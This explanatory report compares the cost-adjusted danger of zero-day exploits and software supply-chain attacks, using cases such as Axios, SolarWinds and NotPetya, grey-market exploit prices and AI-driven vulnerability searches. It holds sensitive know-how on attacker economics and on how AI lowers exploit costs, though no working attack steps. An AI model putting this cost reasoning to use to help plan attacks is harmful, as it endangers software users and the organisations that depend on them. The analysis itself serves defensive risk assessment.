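# Comparing the danger of zero-day exploits and software supply-chain attacks once their cost is counted

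## The two routes and why their cost matters

An attacker can break into many computers at once in two main ways. One is to find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw in widely used software that the maker does not yet know about, and write code that exploits it. The other is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into a program or update that people already trust, and the normal delivery of software carries it to them. Governments and criminals use both.

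To compare zero-day exploits and software supply-chain attacks fairly, an analyst has to consider their cost-adjusted danger, which is the expected harm from an attack relative to the money, skilled labour and time an attacker needs to carry it out. Artificial intelligence can change the comparison by making some of the attacker's work cheaper. Reach, meaning the number of systems an attack could affect, is a poor guide to danger by itself. An attack that works on ten million machines is less worrying if only a few governments have the resources to develop it than if a lone criminal does.

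Cost also affects when attackers switch from one route to the other, which is called substitution. ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, suggested in its *Threat Landscape for Supply Chain Attacks* that attackers may have turned to suppliers because their intended targets had become harder to attack directly. ENISA did not test this explanation. If it is right, making one route more expensive pushes some attackers to the other, and a technology that makes the first route cheaper draws them back.

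### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that leaves a system open to attack. Most are programming mistakes. An exploit is code that uses one or more flaws to do something the system's owner has not allowed. Finding flaws and writing exploits are separate tasks that call for different skills, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI.

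Finding a flaw does not always lead to a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video inside many other products. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Yet Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The number of flaws found therefore doesn't show how many can be used in attacks, and the price that matters to an attacker is that of a working exploit.

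Exploits also differ in what they let an attacker do. Some only give more privileges to an attacker who already has a limited account on the machine. Others break out of a sandbox, a walled-off area in which a system runs code it does not trust. Remote code execution, the ability to run one's own code on someone else's computer from a distance, is worth much more. Modern systems have several layers of defence, so attackers often need an exploit chain, in which each exploit gets them past one layer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview built one on its own by combining several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The chain gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Halstead and Righetti place what they call elite exploits at the top of the range. These need no action by the victim, give high privileges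 remotely and work on more than ten million systems.

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so there is no patch, or update that repairs it. Once the maker has known about the flaw for some number of days, *n*, it is called an n-day vulnerability. Attackers can often still use it then, because the maker needs time to write a patch and users take time to install it, sometimes years. A zero-day therefore loses value to its owner once somebody notices it, since from then on it works only against users who have not yet updated.

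### Trusted software and three ways to corrupt it

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They use packages written by others, called dependencies, which often have dependencies of their own, so a small application can rely on code from hundreds of strangers. Most of this code comes from package registries, which are public indexes such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Each package's maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, upload new versions there. Willison (2026) observes that an attacker could get in through anyone with publishing rights to any package in this network of dependencies.

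New versions of a package spread quickly because many projects let their tools fetch the latest release without anyone looking at it, and the registries impose no waiting period. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports one critic's complaint that registries treat publishing a package and distributing it to the public as the same act when they are different. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. The security firm Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds later, according to VentureBeat (2026).

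ENISA defines a supply-chain attack as a combination of at least two attacks, one on a supplier and another that uses the supplier to reach its customers. This definition is broad enough that ENISA's list includes the 2020 theft of customer records from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, which criminals followed up with fraudulent emails and counterfeit devices. In the narrower category of *software* supply-chain attacks, the attacker inserts malicious code upstream, and it reaches victims through software or updates they already trust. These attacks take three forms.

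In an **account takeover**, the attacker steals a real maintainer's credentials and uses them to publish a malicious version, as happened with Axios. According to the maintainer's own description, which Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4] --&gt; plain-crypto-js [4.2.0][4.2.1]*, passed on to a security mailing list, people posing as a company and its founder deceived him for about two weeks. They got malware onto his computer and, through it, his npm credentials. The malicious versions stayed up for just under three hours. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the attack to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea. They put the usual weekly downloads of the two affected release lines at over 100 million and 83 million. These numbers measure reach rather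 than harm, and they overstate even reach because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

In a **build-system compromise**, the attacker alters software while its maker is compiling or releasing it. SolarWinds, which sells network-management software, discovered in December 2020 that its Orion product had been compromised this way. Attackers had been inside the company's network for an extended period and had added their code during the build, so customers downloaded it from SolarWinds as part of the genuine product. ENISA reports that investigators attributed the operation to APT29, a Russian espionage group.

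In **maintainer infiltration**, the attacker earns a trusted role through months or years of useful contributions rather than stealing one. The usual example is the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux systems.

It is hard to say how common each form is, but one survey gives an idea. Filippo Valsorda looked for the root causes of 18 compromises of open-source projects in 2024 and 2025. Five began with phishing and about five more with stolen long-lived credentials, according to Willison's summary in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*. Three were what Willison (2025) calls a "control handoff", in which a maintainer gave access to someone who later proved untrustworthy. This is close to infiltration, though the newcomer may not have planned any harm from the start. Most of the remaining cases involved automated workflows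 that could leak credentials. On this evidence, the typical open-source compromise starts with a compromised password or access token, and planned infiltration is the exception.

### Where the routes touch

The two routes are less distinct than their definitions make them seem, and where the line between them falls affects every later count of cost and harm.

Log4Shell, which emerged in December 2021, was a flaw in a logging component used in a vast number of Java programs. Companies inherited it through the supply chain, in software they had not written, but nobody had planted it. Earlier that year, ENISA had considered a similar case, in which attackers spent three years breaking into outdated installations of Centreon, a monitoring tool. ENISA declined to call this a supply-chain attack because the flaws were unintentional and nobody had compromised the supplier. By the same reasoning,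 Log4Shell was an ordinary vulnerability. People often count it as a supply-chain attack, and so attribute its harm to the wrong route.

ENISA also leaves out look-alike packages, which attackers upload to a registry under names close to those of well-known packages. Victims install them by mistake, and the real packages remain clean. Large totals of "malicious packages" can include many look-alikes, so they are a poor measure of how often attackers corrupt software that people already rely on.

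Attackers can also use a zero-day to break into the supplier. ENISA lists one among the possible ways into SolarWinds, alongside password guessing and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). In 66% of the 24 supply-chain attacks that ENISA studied, from January 2020 to early July 2021, the supplier either did not know how the attackers had got in or did not say. When attackers do use a zero-day to get in, its price is part of the cost of the supply-chain attack, and an estimate that omits it will make the attack look cheaper than it was.

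Some operations use both routes. In July 2021 attackers exploited a zero-day in Kaseya's remote-management software and used the software's own update mechanism to send ransomware to businesses whose systems it managed. ENISA wrote its account within weeks, while investigators were still working out which servers the attackers had used, so some details may be wrong. Even with perfect information, any division of the damage between the zero-day and the trusted update would be arbitrary. NotPetya, the destructive worm of 2017, combined the routes differently. It arrived through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread with the help of exploits that were by then n-days. Halstead and Righetti recount that these exploits had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

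### Why the question became pressing in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, one week after the Axios attack, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic decided against a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before models of this kind became common.

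Outsiders could check little of this at first. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues could not responsibly describe them, and they had partly extrapolated their figure for the serious ones. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Later evidence has mostly supported the announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also judged the model a step up from its predecessors.

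The larger change was in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, on an index based mostly on exploit-writing tests. Epoch AI was less sure about progress in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and a surge in spending on the search could explain much of the rise. The search yielded a single low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data.

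Meanwhile, attackers kept compromising trusted packages, and none of the well-documented attacks needed a model like Mythos. Larsen and colleagues note that a different group poisoned software associated with Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM in the weeks around the Axios attack. They warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets may now be in circulation and available for further attacks. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *More, and More Extensive, Supply Chain Attacks*, counted two major open-source compromises in the first quarter of 2026, after four in all of 2025 and very few before that. The count is informal, based on searches, memory and some help from AI, and the numbers are too small to establish a trend. It also excludes the further compromises that several of these attacks caused. Soon afterwards came Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole credentials from the users of one package to publish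 itself in others. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* discussed the worm alongside the Anthropic announcement and concluded that access to Mythos would not necessarily have prevented it.

People drew opposite lessons from that spring. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that AI was mainly making familiar methods faster and cheaper, and that defenders who fixate on AI-made zero-days "risk preparing for the wrong fight". Halstead and Righetti worry about the exploits. They point out that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security has since left such attacks largely to states, and they think the difficulty of developing elite exploits is now the main limit on who can carry them out. An AI that removed that limit could let individuals launch such attacks again.

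These positions conflict less than they seem to. CSIS describes what attackers do at current prices, while Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if one very expensive step became cheap. But CSIS does not estimate the cost of either route, and Halstead and Righetti deliberately exclude phishing and social engineering, the usual openings for an account takeover, from their model. Deciding which route is more worrying requires a cost for each and a measure of harm that is fair to both.

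## Choosing what to measure

An analyst comparing zero-day exploits with supply-chain attacks has to decide what counts as harm and what counts as cost before collecting any numbers. These decisions can determine which kind of attack looks more dangerous.

### The attacker's calculation

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple model of how a criminal values an attack. Their criminal is a capable group, though weaker than a state's hackers, that wants money and has limited funds and working time. An attack is worth this much to the group:

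*value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit*

The profit is what the group makes from each victim after paying to turn access into money. The group also pays a fixed cost before it reaches its first victim, and this cost is the same for ten victims as for ten million.

Criminals have concentrated on popular software, even though it is the best defended, because the cost of an exploit rises more slowly than the number of users it can reach. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that each user yields $1 and that the exploit for the popular program costs $1 million. The attacker makes a profit of $9 million. If the exploit for the little-used program costs $50,000, the attacker takes in $10,000 and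 loses $40,000. Ransomware suits this strategy because it works on any machine that holds data and the attacker need not study each victim.

Much little-used software has therefore escaped attack because it wasn't worth anyone's time. Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models could end this protection by lowering the fixed cost of an exploit. In the invented example, the small program becomes worth attacking once its exploit costs less than $10,000. In May 2025 they thought models could exploit simple flaws in such programs but not the most secure systems. Mythos Preview has since made that judgement out of date, but the argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on it.

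Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that if an automated attempt costs almost nothing, an attacker can fail nearly every time and still make money. They also expect attackers to use neglected programs as a way into more sensitive systems connected to them. The number of people who use such a program then understates the number affected by an attack on it. The same is true of small packages that many other programs depend on.

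The formula was written for exploits, but it also fits supply-chain attacks. In an account takeover, the fixed cost is what the attacker spends to get the maintainer's credentials, and the number affected depends on how many people install the malicious version before someone removes it.

### From profit to harm

An attacker's earnings are a poor guide to the damage an attack does. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry, a ransomware worm that North Korea released in May 2017, did about $1 billion of economic harm, while the accounts collecting the ransom received only $250,000, or one dollar for every $4,000 of damage. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files, and its makers wanted to hurt Ukraine rather than earn money, so it would count as worthless if measured by profit. The gap between earnings and damage is narrower in ordinary ransomware.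 A worked case in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes an average payment of $165,000 and harm of $800,000 for each successful attack.

For public policy, then, harm to society should replace the attacker's profit. The formula also needs a probability, since many attempts fail:

*expected harm per attempt = probability of success × harm per victim × number of victims*

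The attacker's cost should now be counted separately from the harm and compared with it, because money an attacker spends does not offset a victim's losses. The attacker pays this cost whether or not an attempt works, so if 2% of attempts succeed, the attacker pays for an average of fifty attempts per success.

Success needs a definition because it depends on who the target is and how far the attacker has to get. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, asked experts to rate ways of stealing an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work). It told them to imagine an average technology company with only basic protections, and to count an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. The experts broadly agreed about attacks that run unauthorised code, which include exploiting individual zero-days, but differed widely about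 supply-chain attacks. Any success rate for supply-chain attacks therefore starts from weaker expert agreement.

The measured harm depends on whose losses are included. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of NotPetya's damage that explained its method. It estimated that the companies directly hit lost $1.8 billion, and that including the losses of businesses that depended on them raised the total to $9.1 billion. Some of the dependent businesses' lost sales may have gone to competitors, in which case society as a whole lost less. Halstead and Righetti count only economic damage, which leaves out espionage such as the SolarWinds operation. States use both zero-day exploits and supply-chain attacks to spy, so a purely economic measure understates the harm from both, by amounts that are hard to estimate.

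### Price and production cost

The cost of an exploit can mean what someone pays to make it or what a buyer pays to own it. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that the two should be kept separate. In their account, production cost limits how many exploits reach the market but does not set the price, which depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the sale is exclusive, what legal risk it carries and what else would do the same job.

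The gap between an exploit's market price and its development cost is large enough to change a comparison. Halstead and Righetti put the price of an elite exploit on the grey market, where brokers buy exploits to sell to governments, at $1 million to $7 million. They roughly estimate that developing one costs $100,000 to $1 million. Dividing harm by the market price therefore gives a figure several times lower than dividing it by the development cost. Comparing the market price of an exploit with the labour cost of a supply-chain attack would bias the result towards finding supply-chain attacks more dangerous for their cost.

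The right cost figure depends on how the attacker got the exploit. A buyer pays the purchase price. A team that writes its own exploit pays wages, including wages for searches that found nothing, and gives up the sale price if it could have sold the exploit. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya used leaked National Security Agency exploits, so they paid neither a purchase price nor wages to develop them. Microsoft had already released a patch, so they also had little reason to save the exploits for later.

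RAND points out that states build tools and infrastructure for repeated use, so one more attack costs them much less than one built from scratch. A figure such as "$500,000 for a Chrome exploit" may be accurate for a newcomer but far too high for an intelligence agency that already has several.

### Who can afford an attack

Cost matters mainly because it limits who can attack. RAND sorts cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and has kept the scale in later work such as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's summary of each level's upper limit and their estimate of how many actors can reach that level but no higher.

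| Level | Budget for one operation | Staff | Time | Typical actor | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| OC2 | $10,000 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | $1 million | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Well-known criminal group | 100–1,000 |
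| OC4 | $10 million | 100 people with varied skills | A year | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 1,000 leading experts | Years | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The counts come from a small survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, and Halstead and Righetti call them uncertain. A state counts as one actor, however many hacking teams it runs. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, so a state can also carry out a cheap OC2 operation, and often will.

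RAND's OC levels are unevenly spaced. The budget rises a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, while the number of actors falls by roughly the same factor. A technology that cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $10,000 could put it within reach of tens of thousands more people. A cut from $10 million to $1 million would add a few hundred groups. There is no sharp line at $10,000, and RAND describes its levels as thresholds along a continuum. Even so, the same percentage saving can matter much more at one point on the scale than at another.

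An attacker's capacity also depends on more than money. Halstead and Righetti think a ten-person criminal group probably has the budget to develop an elite exploit, but they put the chance that it could do so within a year at between 1% and 10%. In their survey, the median expert said 1% and the median forecaster said 25%. Counting everyone who can afford an attack will overstate the number who can carry it out, especially when the work requires rare skills.

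### Four measures and an invented example

There are at least four ways to combine cost, success and harm. Harm per attempt is the average damage each time someone tries an attack. Harm per dollar is that average divided by the cost of an attempt. Harm within a fixed budget is the damage a particular attacker could do with a given sum. Total yearly harm is the damage from a year's attempts by every actor able to make them.

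An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Attack A costs $1 million, succeeds 10% of the time and does $500 million of harm when it works. Attack B costs $10,000, succeeds 2% of the time and does $20 million of harm. Suppose that 300 actors can afford A, and 50,300 can afford B (the same 300 plus 50,000 smaller ones). The figures of 300 and 50,000 are within the survey's ranges for OC3 and OC2, and leave out the few dozen states above those levels.

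| Measure (invented figures) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per attempt | $50 million | $400,000 |
| Expected harm per dollar | $50 | $40 |
| Expected harm from a $100,000 budget | None | $4 million |
| Expected harm from a $1 million budget | $50 million | $40 million |
| Expected yearly harm if every able actor tries once | $15 billion | About $20 billion |

Attack A looks 125 times worse than attack B per attempt but only slightly worse per dollar. If everyone who can afford each attack tries it, B does more harm in total because more people can use it. Together they spend $503 million on B, compared with $300 million for A.

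The measure based on a fixed budget behaves less smoothly than a ratio, because an attacker can only pay for whole attempts. An attacker with $100,000 cannot attempt A at all. With $1.5 million, the attacker can try A once, for $50 million of expected harm, or B 150 times, for $60 million. At $2 million, A again has the higher expected harm. Repeated attempts also make the outcome more predictable. If each attempt is independent, 100 tries at B have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, while a single try at A for the same money has a 10% chance. But at three weeks each, 100 tries would occupy one person for almost six years, so an attacker can run out of staff time long before running out of money.

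Each measure suits a different purpose. A company planning how to recover from an attack needs to know how much harm a successful one does. Someone studying a known criminal group should look at what the group can do with its budget and staff. A government deciding which capabilities to worry about needs the total harm per year, since it has to deal with all the attackers at once. Harm per dollar helps in estimating these figures, but it doesn't show how many people have the money to attack.

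The yearly total is also the hardest measure to know. B's total exceeds A's only if more than 125 times as many actors can afford B, and in the example the factor is 168. The survey's ranges are wide enough to put the factor well above or below 125. With 1,000 actors at OC3 and 10,000 at OC2, it is 11 and A is far worse, but with 100 and 100,000, it is about 1,000 and B is far worse. An analyst with perfect figures for cost, success and harm could therefore still get the ranking wrong by miscounting the attackers.

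### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that everyone who can attack does. If only half of the 50,000 smaller actors try B, its total falls to about $10 billion, and A's total is again the larger. Estimates of willingness are poor, particularly for organised groups. Halstead and Righetti asked for the chance that at least one ten-person criminal team would be willing to release a data-destroying worm in a given year, if it could. Their own answer was 4%, while the median expert said 60% and the median forecaster 90%. Each figure is the chance that *at least one* team is willing, so multiplying it by the number of teams would be a mistake. To calculate a yearly total, an analyst needs the share of actors who would attack and how often they would try.

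Willingness to attack depends on the size of the attack, because criminal groups have reason to avoid causing so much damage that governments come after them. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million machines, hardly used the resulting network because it had attracted too much attention. Russia, which rarely prosecutes its hackers, arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. Capable criminals may therefore be less willing to carry out an attack like A than its potential harm suggests. A hobbyist who wants to show off, or a state at war, may not be deterred in the same way.

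If all 50,300 actors tried B, about 1,000 would succeed, but many would hit the same organisations, and wiping an already wiped computer does little extra damage. Defenders would also react by patching the flaws or removing the packages that the first attackers had used. Halstead and Righetti limit their main estimate to the first major worm partly because they saw no good way to model whether it would, on balance, frighten companies into improving their security or inspire imitators. Simple multiplication is therefore least reliable for the very large attacks that cause the most concern, and works best for small attacks on separate victims.

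### Substitution

Attackers usually have a goal and can switch between routes to it. Pesoli and colleagues list known vulnerabilities, stolen credentials, exposed equipment, social engineering, insiders and supply-chain access as options that can be cheaper than developing a new exploit. The danger a new capability adds is therefore the difference between what attackers can do with it and what they could already do by their best existing route.

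Suppose an attacker can steal a company's customer records with a zero-day for $1 million or through a compromised package for $50,000, with equal chances of success. If AI reduces the price of the zero-day to $100,000, its harm per dollar rises tenfold, but the attacker still uses the package and the company is no worse off. Now suppose the company's suppliers improve their security until the package attack costs $2 million. The attacker switches to the zero-day and pays $100,000. Without the earlier fall in price, the attack would have cost $1 million, so the cheaper zero-day has cancelled most of the benefit of the new defence.

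CSIS's warning about a fixation on AI-made zero-days makes sense in these terms, since cheaper, familiar methods will often work. But one method can substitute for another only if both serve the same goal. Someone who steals a maintainer's credentials reaches the people who install the maintainer's package, while an elite exploit can spread to machines whose owners have never heard of it. That difference may not matter to an attacker who wants one company's data, but it will matter a great deal to one who wants to disable as many computers as possible.

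Attackers sometimes combine the two routes, as NotPetya did with a corrupted update and leaked exploits. In such operations, a cheaper exploit makes a compromised update more valuable, so attackers may use both more.

### When a few attacks do most of the harm

All four measures rely on averages, and averages work badly when most of the harm comes from a few events. Halstead and Righetti count only two data-destroying worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage: WannaCry, at about $1 billion, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion. Averaged over the years to 2025, their damage comes to something like $1 billion a year. But both attacks happened in 2017, and without NotPetya the total would be about 90% lower.

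Luck also affected the size of these events. WannaCry stopped encrypting new machines after seven hours because a researcher found its kill switch. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of either worm could plausibly have done about $100 billion of damage. Calculating a ratio from the recorded losses counts that good luck as a property of the attack.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. An analyst who relies on records of past attacks will tend to underrate a route whose worst case has not yet happened. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $50 billion of harm, and no effect otherwise, has an expected harm of $50 million per attempt, the same as attack A's. An analyst who recorded 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and might conclude that the attack was a waste of the attacker's money.

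Attacks with the same average harm can also call for different responses. A society can absorb a thousand separate losses of $10 million more easily than one loss of $10 billion that stops hospitals and ports on the same day. Some AI rules already consider the size of a single disaster. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic economic harm at $1 billion, and OpenAI's safety framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. Harm per dollar doesn't show whether an attack might cross such a threshold, so an analyst also needs to estimate the chance of a very large loss. Halstead and Righetti therefore asked their respondents for both the total damage they expected and the probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage.

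## Estimating what a zero-day exploit costs

Published costs for "an exploit" range from eight cents, for proving that a flaw in a small package is real, to $20 million, for a complete and secret way into any smartphone. The figures differ so much because developing a zero-day exploit takes several kinds of work, and most figures cover only one or two of them.

### From a suspected flaw to a usable exploit

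An exploit developer first searches for possible flaws by reading the code or running a tool that feeds the program huge numbers of odd inputs. The developer then validates each candidate by reproducing the fault and checking that it isn't harmless or a duplicate. The next step is to prove impact by showing that the flaw gives an attacker some useful ability, such as reading memory that should be off limits. For well-defended software, the developer also looks for further flaws and joins them into a chain.

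An exploit chain that has worked once on the developer's machine still isn't ready to sell or use. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt, so reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. The exploit then needs maintenance, because any update to the target can break it.

Each step can fail. Pesoli and colleagues note that a team may spend months without finding a suitable flaw. The team may also find a flaw that gives it no useful ability, or build an exploit that the target's defences block.

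AI does not remove the risk. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview over the Linux kernel several thousand times. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from turning any of them into a working exploit. Its successful Linux exploit chains all started from an ordinary account on the machine. The runs therefore have a cost per flaw but no cost per remote exploit.

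### The cost equations

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search campaign into five parts:

*total cost = generation + validation + impact assessment + remediation + triage*

Generation is the cost of producing candidate flaws. When a model does the searching, it equals the number of runs multiplied by the average cost per run of the text the model reads and writes, plus the cost of computers and other tools. Validation is the number of candidates multiplied by the hours spent checking each one and the checker's hourly cost. Impact assessment is calculated the same way, but only for flaws that passed validation. Remediation and triage are the costs of preparing and releasing a fix, which an attacker doesn't pay.

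Two ratios follow:

*cost per confirmed flaw = (generation + validation) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed)*

*cost per exploitable flaw = (generation + validation + impact assessment) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed × share exploitable)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces 100 candidate flaws for $10,000, or $100 each. A specialist who costs $200 an hour spends an hour on each candidate and confirms 20 of them, which raises the total to $30,000, or $1,500 per confirmed flaw. The specialist then spends 15 hours on each confirmed flaw and finds that five are exploitable, which raises the total to $90,000, or $18,000 per exploitable flaw. All three unit costs describe the same campaign, and the model accounts for only $10,000 of the total. A model that produced twice as many candidates but no more real flaws would raise the cost of each real flaw, because the specialist would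 have more candidates to check.

Pesoli and colleagues wrote the equations for defenders, who only need to know that a flaw matters, so they leave out the cost of chaining flaws together and of making an exploit reliable and maintaining it. In this example, an attacker who needed three exploitable flaws would have spent an average of $54,000 before trying to chain them, and three flaws picked at random may not work together. In other respects, attackers spend less than defenders, because they can stop at the first flaw that meets their needs, whereas defenders should look at every plausible report.

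Bynario and Vanta, two of the authors' employers, are security companies and so may have a commercial interest in how people value this kind of work. The equations are ordinary accounting, and readers can use them to find which costs a published figure has left out.

### What buyers offer and what they pay

The best-known prices come from brokers' public lists. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $5 million for an Android one, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. It offered $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, up to $3.5 million for the Safari browser and up to $3 million for Chrome. ForkLog later found the top offers for iPhone and Android unchanged. In 2025 a new company, Advanced Security Solutions, advertised $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone. *New zero-day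 startup offers $20 million* reports that the broker Zerodium offered at most $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015, and attributes the rise since then to stronger demand and better security.

Brokers' advertised prices are offers, and a seller may get much less. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects about 150 prices and grades them by the strength of the evidence, with court records at the top and brokers' price lists near the bottom. It estimates that brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum.

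Actual sales are documented less often, and mostly at lower prices. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux zero-day to a US government agency for $50,000. The agency had offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, so doubt about its reliability seems to have cost him $30,000. Between 2013 and 2015 the surveillance company Hacking Team paid $39,000 to $45,000 each for non-exclusive rights to three Adobe Flash exploits. In 2016 the FBI paid the security firm Azimuth $900,000 for a way into one locked iPhone. These sales are too old to set a price for 2026, but they show how much the price depends on the target and the terms of sale.

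The most informative recent case is that of Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor who stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, or about $162,500 per component. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he signed contracts worth $4 million, or $500,000 per component. Neither average is the price of the code alone, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that the broker also paid him for follow-on support. The theft cost his employer $35 million, far more than he could have earned from it.

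The broker was Operation Zero, which SecurityWeek reported had raised its top offer for iPhone and Android chains from $200,000 to $20 million. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) contrasts that $20 million with the $162,500 to show how far sale prices fall below offers. The contrast overstates the gap, because Williams sold components rather than a complete chain for a phone, and he was in a poor position to bargain because the goods were stolen. Ellis also gives more useful evidence from two former brokers, who said they took a commission of around 15% to 17%.

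Halstead and Righetti's grey-market price range for an elite exploit is about the same as the prices on brokers' lists, so sellers may receive less. AI is more likely to change the cost of development, which they also estimate, than the grey-market price.

### What AI searches have cost

The most quoted AI cost figure comes from tests on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on it about 1,000 times for less than $20,000 in total and got "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues take this to mean 24 to 48, which gives an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding. The number of serious, distinct flaws among them is not public, so each useful finding could cost much more.

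The $20,000 paid for all 1,000 runs and everything they found. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so counting it alone makes the search look more than 400 times cheaper than it was. People have quoted both figures as the cost of one bug, which is misleading.

The most serious flaw the search found lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine remotely, which could do real damage to a network, but it doesn't let the attacker run code or read data. A similar search of FFmpeg, the video program, took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

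The Firefox search gives a better idea of how many reports turn out to be security vulnerabilities. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 examine nearly 6,000 files over two weeks and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 of them, about one in five, as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity.

Pesoli and colleagues rightly treat the other 90 as a burden on reviewers. But according to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 were real bugs, and most had no bearing on security. Mozilla had also encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each crash first. The "share confirmed" in the equations therefore depends partly on what Mozilla and Anthropic agreed to send and count. An attacker would care whether a flaw helps to take over a machine, which is a stricter test than Mozilla's.

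Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the Firefox search, so Pesoli and colleagues worked through a hypothetical example. If the model's work cost $5,000 to $20,000, and each report took an expert half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour, validation would add $5,600 to $56,000. The total would be roughly $480 to $3,450 per accepted vulnerability. In much of this range, the expert costs more than the model. Automatic checks can reduce the expert's share of the cost for memory errors, which a standard tool confirms almost perfectly. They help much less with logic errors, where the program runs as written but not as its designers intended.

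Cheaper models can do some of this work. Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, reproduced Mythos Preview's discovery with other models, including GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, puts the cost of an audit at tens to low hundreds of dollars and argues that a well-organised process matters more than having the most advanced model. The OpenBSD result is weak evidence for that argument, because he already knew what the bug was. His report that GLM 5.1 also searched a widely used library without human steering is better evidence.

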